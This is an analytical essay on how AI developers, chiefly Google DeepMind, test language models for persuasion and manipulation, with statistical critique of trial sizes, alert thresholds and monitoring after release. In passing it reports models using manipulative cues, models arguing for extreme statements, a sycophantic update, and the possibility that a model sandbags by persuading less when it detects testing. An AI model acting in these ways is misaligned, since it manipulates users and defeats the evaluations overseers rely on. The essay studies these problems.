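Persuasion scores partly reflect the model. Hackenburg and colleagues found that larger models were more persuasive when post-training was the same, and the Shanghai experiment is consistent with this. But other factors can affect the scores more than the difference between two models does.

In Google DeepMind's nine studies, Gemini 3 Pro's odds ratio for strengthening a belief was 4.76 in finance but only 1.04 in health, where the information cards did almost as well as the model. If the alert threshold were an odds ratio of 3, the model would exceed it in finance but not in health.

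Tests can also reward something other than skill. When Google DeepMind tested the first Gemini models for persuasion in 2024, the largest one did worse than a smaller one at many tasks. In a test where the model tried to get people to click on a link, repeating the request was surprisingly effective, so a threshold based on that test might have measured how persistent a model was.

Tests of willingness have the same difficulty. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), outside testers used about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and the share of overtly harmful replies was low. Kowal and colleagues found that the same model agreed to argue for nearly every extreme statement they tried. Both results can be right, because the testers counted harmful replies, while Kowal's team asked for persuasion directly and counted attempts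 at it. But a developer and a critic could use these results to support opposite conclusions about the model's safety.

Developers can reduce this problem by keeping the topics, instructions and comparison materials the same, and by including an older model in every trial as an anchor. Suppose the anchor scores 9 points in January and 7 in June because the June participants were harder to persuade. A new model that scores 12 in June is 5 points ahead of the anchor. Comparing it with the anchor's January score would understate that lead as 3 points.

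A fixed test still leaves out the conditions a malicious user would choose, such as the most effective instruction. In Chen and colleagues' November trial, GPT-5 was only about half as persuasive with one instruction as with the other, so a developer that tested only the weaker one would have badly underestimated the model. To account for such conditions, Google DeepMind tries to give models the extra tools and computing power that real users might add. For persuasion, a developer would also need to search for the best instruction and then retest it on new participants, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly luck.

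### From a higher score to severe harm

The argument for linking the two is that a more persuasive model gives a fraudster or propagandist more victims for the same effort. If a model can barely change anyone's mind under the best conditions, a campaign that relies on its arguments will probably fail.

However, a threshold on persuasive effect does not account for how many people a model reaches. A model with a 5-point effect that reaches 10 million people changes far more minds than one with a 15-point effect that reaches 10,000, yet only the second would cross a 10-point threshold. Velez and colleagues' field experiment also found that models that were very persuasive in a survey trial had almost no effect in daily use.

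The score also counts honest persuasion, so a model that talks people into getting a worthwhile vaccine can score as high as one that talks them out of it. Developers could test only false or harmful claims, but they would then be limited to claims mild enough to test on volunteers.

Averages are an especially poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose 3,000 people talk to a model and none of them is drawn towards violence. When a trial finds no cases among n people, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 ÷ n, so the true rate here could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. That would be 10,000 people among 10 million users. The true number may be zero, but no affordable trial would be large enough to show that.

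These objections make a low score more informative than a high one. A low score under demanding conditions is some evidence that a model couldn't run an effective persuasion campaign, though not that it is safe for every vulnerable person. A high score shows only that the model could be effective. A developer would also need to know its likely uses and reach to judge the danger, so a high score is better treated as a reason to investigate than as proof of danger.

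### What 610 participants can show

The Gemini 3 Pro report is the clearest public example of a developer applying a manipulation threshold. Google DeepMind recruited 610 people in the United Kingdom. Of these, 421 talked to a model that was instructed to persuade them and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use. The other 189 read cards with common arguments on the topic. The researchers recorded changes in opinion and whether people signed a petition or were willing to donate to a cause.

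Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both did better than the cards on most measures. The difference between the two models was not statistically significant. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro showed "no significant uplift versus prior models", was not near the alert thresholds and had not reached the dangerous level.

"No significant uplift" can easily be misread as "no uplift". Suppose that 421 people talked to each model and that Gemini 2.5 Pro changed the beliefs of 30% of them. The standard error of the difference between the two models is then

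√(2 × 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 421) ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points

For the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, that difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84), or roughly 9 points. Gemini 3 Pro would have to change the beliefs of about 39% of people for the trial to reliably detect an improvement. If the true figure were 35%, the trial would fail to detect the improvement about two times in three.

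Even this may be too optimistic, because 421 and 189 add up to the full 610 participants. If the 421 people were split between the two models, each model had about 210, and the trial would reliably detect only gaps of at least 12 or 13 points.

The result is therefore weak evidence that the models were equally persuasive. It is stronger evidence against a large jump, such as from 30% to 50%, because either design would almost certainly have detected one.

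Small gains can also add up over several releases. If each new model persuaded 4 more people in every 100 than the last, four releases would add 16 percentage points, but a trial of this size would probably find no significant difference between most successive models. Comparing every model with the same cards protects against this, provided the topics and kind of participant also stay the same.

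In February 2026, Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's highest odds ratio for a change in belief was 3.6, the same as Gemini 3 Pro's, and that the model did not reach the alert threshold. But identical maximum scores don't show that two models are identical, because each score is the largest of several uncertain results.

With 421 people in the model group and 189 in the card group, the odds ratio of 3.6 would have a 95% interval from about 2.3 to 5.6, assuming that 15% of the card group changed their beliefs. If the alert threshold is 20, the model is well below it, but if it is 5, the model might already be above it. The Gemini 3 Pro report doesn't give the threshold, so outsiders can't check the company's claim that the results were not near it.

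A better rule would require the developer to show that any increase is small. Suppose the developer decides in advance that an increase of 5 points would be tolerable, and a new model passes only if the top of the confidence interval for the increase is below 5. With 421 people per model, if the two models had identical results, the interval would run from about −6 to +6 and the new model would fail. With about 1,300 people per model, a new model that was truly no more persuasive would pass 80% of the time, so the developer would benefit from running a larger trial instead of a smaller one.

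A large company can afford a trial of that size, since academic groups have run much bigger ones. Time may be the greater obstacle, because a test of whether effects last a month takes at least a month, and the developer may have changed the model by then. Testing with simulated users would be much faster, but in Google DeepMind's research, simulated users drew out manipulative cues more than twice as often as real people did.

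Google DeepMind also measured how often the models used manipulative cues. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether or not it was instructed to persuade. The company found no evidence that this made the model more effective, but it relied on the same comparison, which could easily miss a difference of several points.

### What happens above the line

The hacking tests in the same report show how an alert can work. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, and crossed the alert threshold. Google DeepMind then gave it 13 harder challenges that simulated complete attacks. It solved none of them from start to finish, so the company concluded that the model was below the dangerous level and kept its existing safeguards.

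It isn't clear what the harder test for manipulation would be. It might last weeks instead of minutes, or measure actions that require more commitment than signing a petition. Researchers have run long experiments and experiments with real donations, but no developer has published a plan to use either kind as the harder test after an alert.

Under the Google DeepMind framework, when a model crosses an alert threshold, experts assess how close it is to the dangerous level and prepare a response. The response will usually include safeguards, but if the experts judge that the model is still far from the dangerous level, the company may adjust the alert threshold instead. This is sensible if the threshold was set too low, but it also lets a company avoid acting by raising its own threshold, and nobody outside the company would notice if the threshold is unpublished.

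The available safeguards are less suited to manipulation than to weapons. Google DeepMind recommends protecting models that reach its manipulation threshold against theft by criminals and insiders. It argues against more expensive security because the harm would come more slowly and society could defend itself. Such protection would stop someone from stealing the model and removing its safeguards, but it would not prevent persuasion through the company's own product.

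The framework's other options include safety training, monitoring, suspending accounts and verifying users. A company can train a model to refuse requests for a nerve agent recipe with little effect on ordinary users. But persuasion is part of many things people want from a chatbot, such as help with a cover letter or reasons to take their medicine. If facts make models persuasive, training them to be less persuasive in general could also make them less informative.

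Narrower responses seem more practical. Developers can train models to refuse to argue for violence, and Kowal and colleagues found that recent GPT and Claude models almost always refused. Developers can also ban covert political campaigns and limit how many persuasive messages one account can send. They would still need to test whether these measures work. The Google DeepMind report on Gemini 4 Argon has sections on tests of the model's safeguards against hacking and against chemical and biological misuse, but no corresponding section for manipulation.

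Competition also complicates the response. When Google DeepMind decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider whether other public models have similar abilities and weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk. This reasoning is sound for one company, but if every company follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

### Six candidate measures

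| Measure | Does it depend mainly on the model? | Link to severe harm | Can a developer measure it before release? | Most suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect against a control condition | Partly; topic, instructions and comparison group also matter | Weak, because it includes honest persuasion | Yes, with a few thousand people | Alert threshold |
| Lead over expert humans | Partly; depends on the experts and the medium | Weak | Yes, but experts are expensive | Occasional benchmark |
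| Exposure-weighted effect | No; depends heavily on the product and its users | The most direct | Only as a forecast | Monitoring after release |
| Emotional response | Partly; depends on the reader and the stated author | Unclear, because comfort and fear both count | Yes | Finding replies that distress people |
| Engagement | No; depends on habits, needs and product design | Unclear, because it mixes usefulness with attachment | Only roughly, in limited tests | Finding heavy users to study further |
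| Manipulative cues | Mostly, if the prompts and the judge stay the same | Uncertain, because cues don't reliably predict success | Yes, cheaply | Comparing versions of a model |

Being more persuasive than expert humans is the easiest of these thresholds to explain to the public. But AI models have already beaten professional canvassers and champion debaters in text conversations, so if that were the threshold, several companies would have crossed it by 2026. Nobody has shown that catastrophe followed, though harm from persuasion could be hard to detect. This threshold also compares one model with one person, while much of the worry about AI is that a single model can hold millions of conversations at once.

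The exposure-weighted effect is the measure closest to what people fear, but a developer can't know it before release. The developer can estimate the effect of one conversation but has to guess how often such conversations will happen, and that guess may be wrong by a factor of ten. For example, in Anthropic's data, the share of Claude conversations about elections rose about tenfold between September and Election Day.

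That leaves persuasive effect and manipulative cues as the most practical measures before release, and each partly makes up for the other's weaknesses. A model that persuades more while using fewer manipulative cues may be explaining things better. A rise in both deserves a closer look, even if neither result is alarming alone. Neither measure would detect a model that misleads people by cherry-picking facts, so evaluators also have to check whether its audience ends up better informed.

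### A number before release and monitoring afterwards

The best argument for publishing a numerical threshold is that it binds the company. OpenAI had no such constraint when it released its sycophantic update despite its testers' doubts. A threshold agreed in advance makes such a decision harder to rationalise. It also lets outsiders repeat the test and object if the company raises the limit just as a model approaches it.

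A numerical threshold matters most for open models, which anyone can download. The developer can't watch how people use them or withdraw them after a problem, so the decision to release is its last chance to prevent harm. Hackenburg and colleagues also showed that outsiders can make a small open model about 50% more persuasive with a reward model. A threshold for open models would therefore have to cover the model after such improvements as well as the version released.

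Critics of a numerical threshold can reply that any figure chosen today would be arbitrary. Nobody knows whether severe harm becomes likely at 15 points, at 40 or at no particular level. A published threshold would also tempt companies to pass the test without making the model safer, for instance by writing stronger cards for the comparison group. A model might also argue less forcefully when it detects that it is being tested.

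Monitoring after release avoids some of this guesswork because it covers the actual product, users and topics. A company can track how often people ask for voting advice, whether answers favour one side and how often manipulative cues appear. If a problem emerges, the company can change the model's instructions within hours, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Google DeepMind says it may update its risk assessments with information from monitoring, including incident reports.

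But logs of conversations don't show what people would have believed otherwise. To find out, a company could ask for volunteers, randomly give half of them an older model, and survey both groups' opinions. Detecting a one-percentage-point difference in support for a policy that half the public favours would take about 39,000 people per group. A university would struggle to recruit that many, but a company with hundreds of millions of chatbot users would need only a small fraction of them. The volunteers might differ from everyone else. The comparison would also miss any influence that both models shared, so ideally some volunteers would use no chatbot for a while.

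Monitoring also depends on whether the company is willing to look and to report what it finds. A company whose chatbot is slanting the news on its owner's orders won't publish evidence of it. Outside auditors can check the answers a chatbot gives them, but they can't check what it tells a particular user after months of conversation unless that user shares the conversation.

For a chatbot that the developer hosts, the most defensible arrangement is probably to publish an alert threshold low enough to be crossed occasionally, and to respond to an alert with a larger trial and closer monitoring instead of an automatic ban. A false alarm would then take a few weeks to resolve and require paying some participants. For an open model, an alert has to delay the release until the larger trial is finished, because the developer can't fix copies people have already downloaded.
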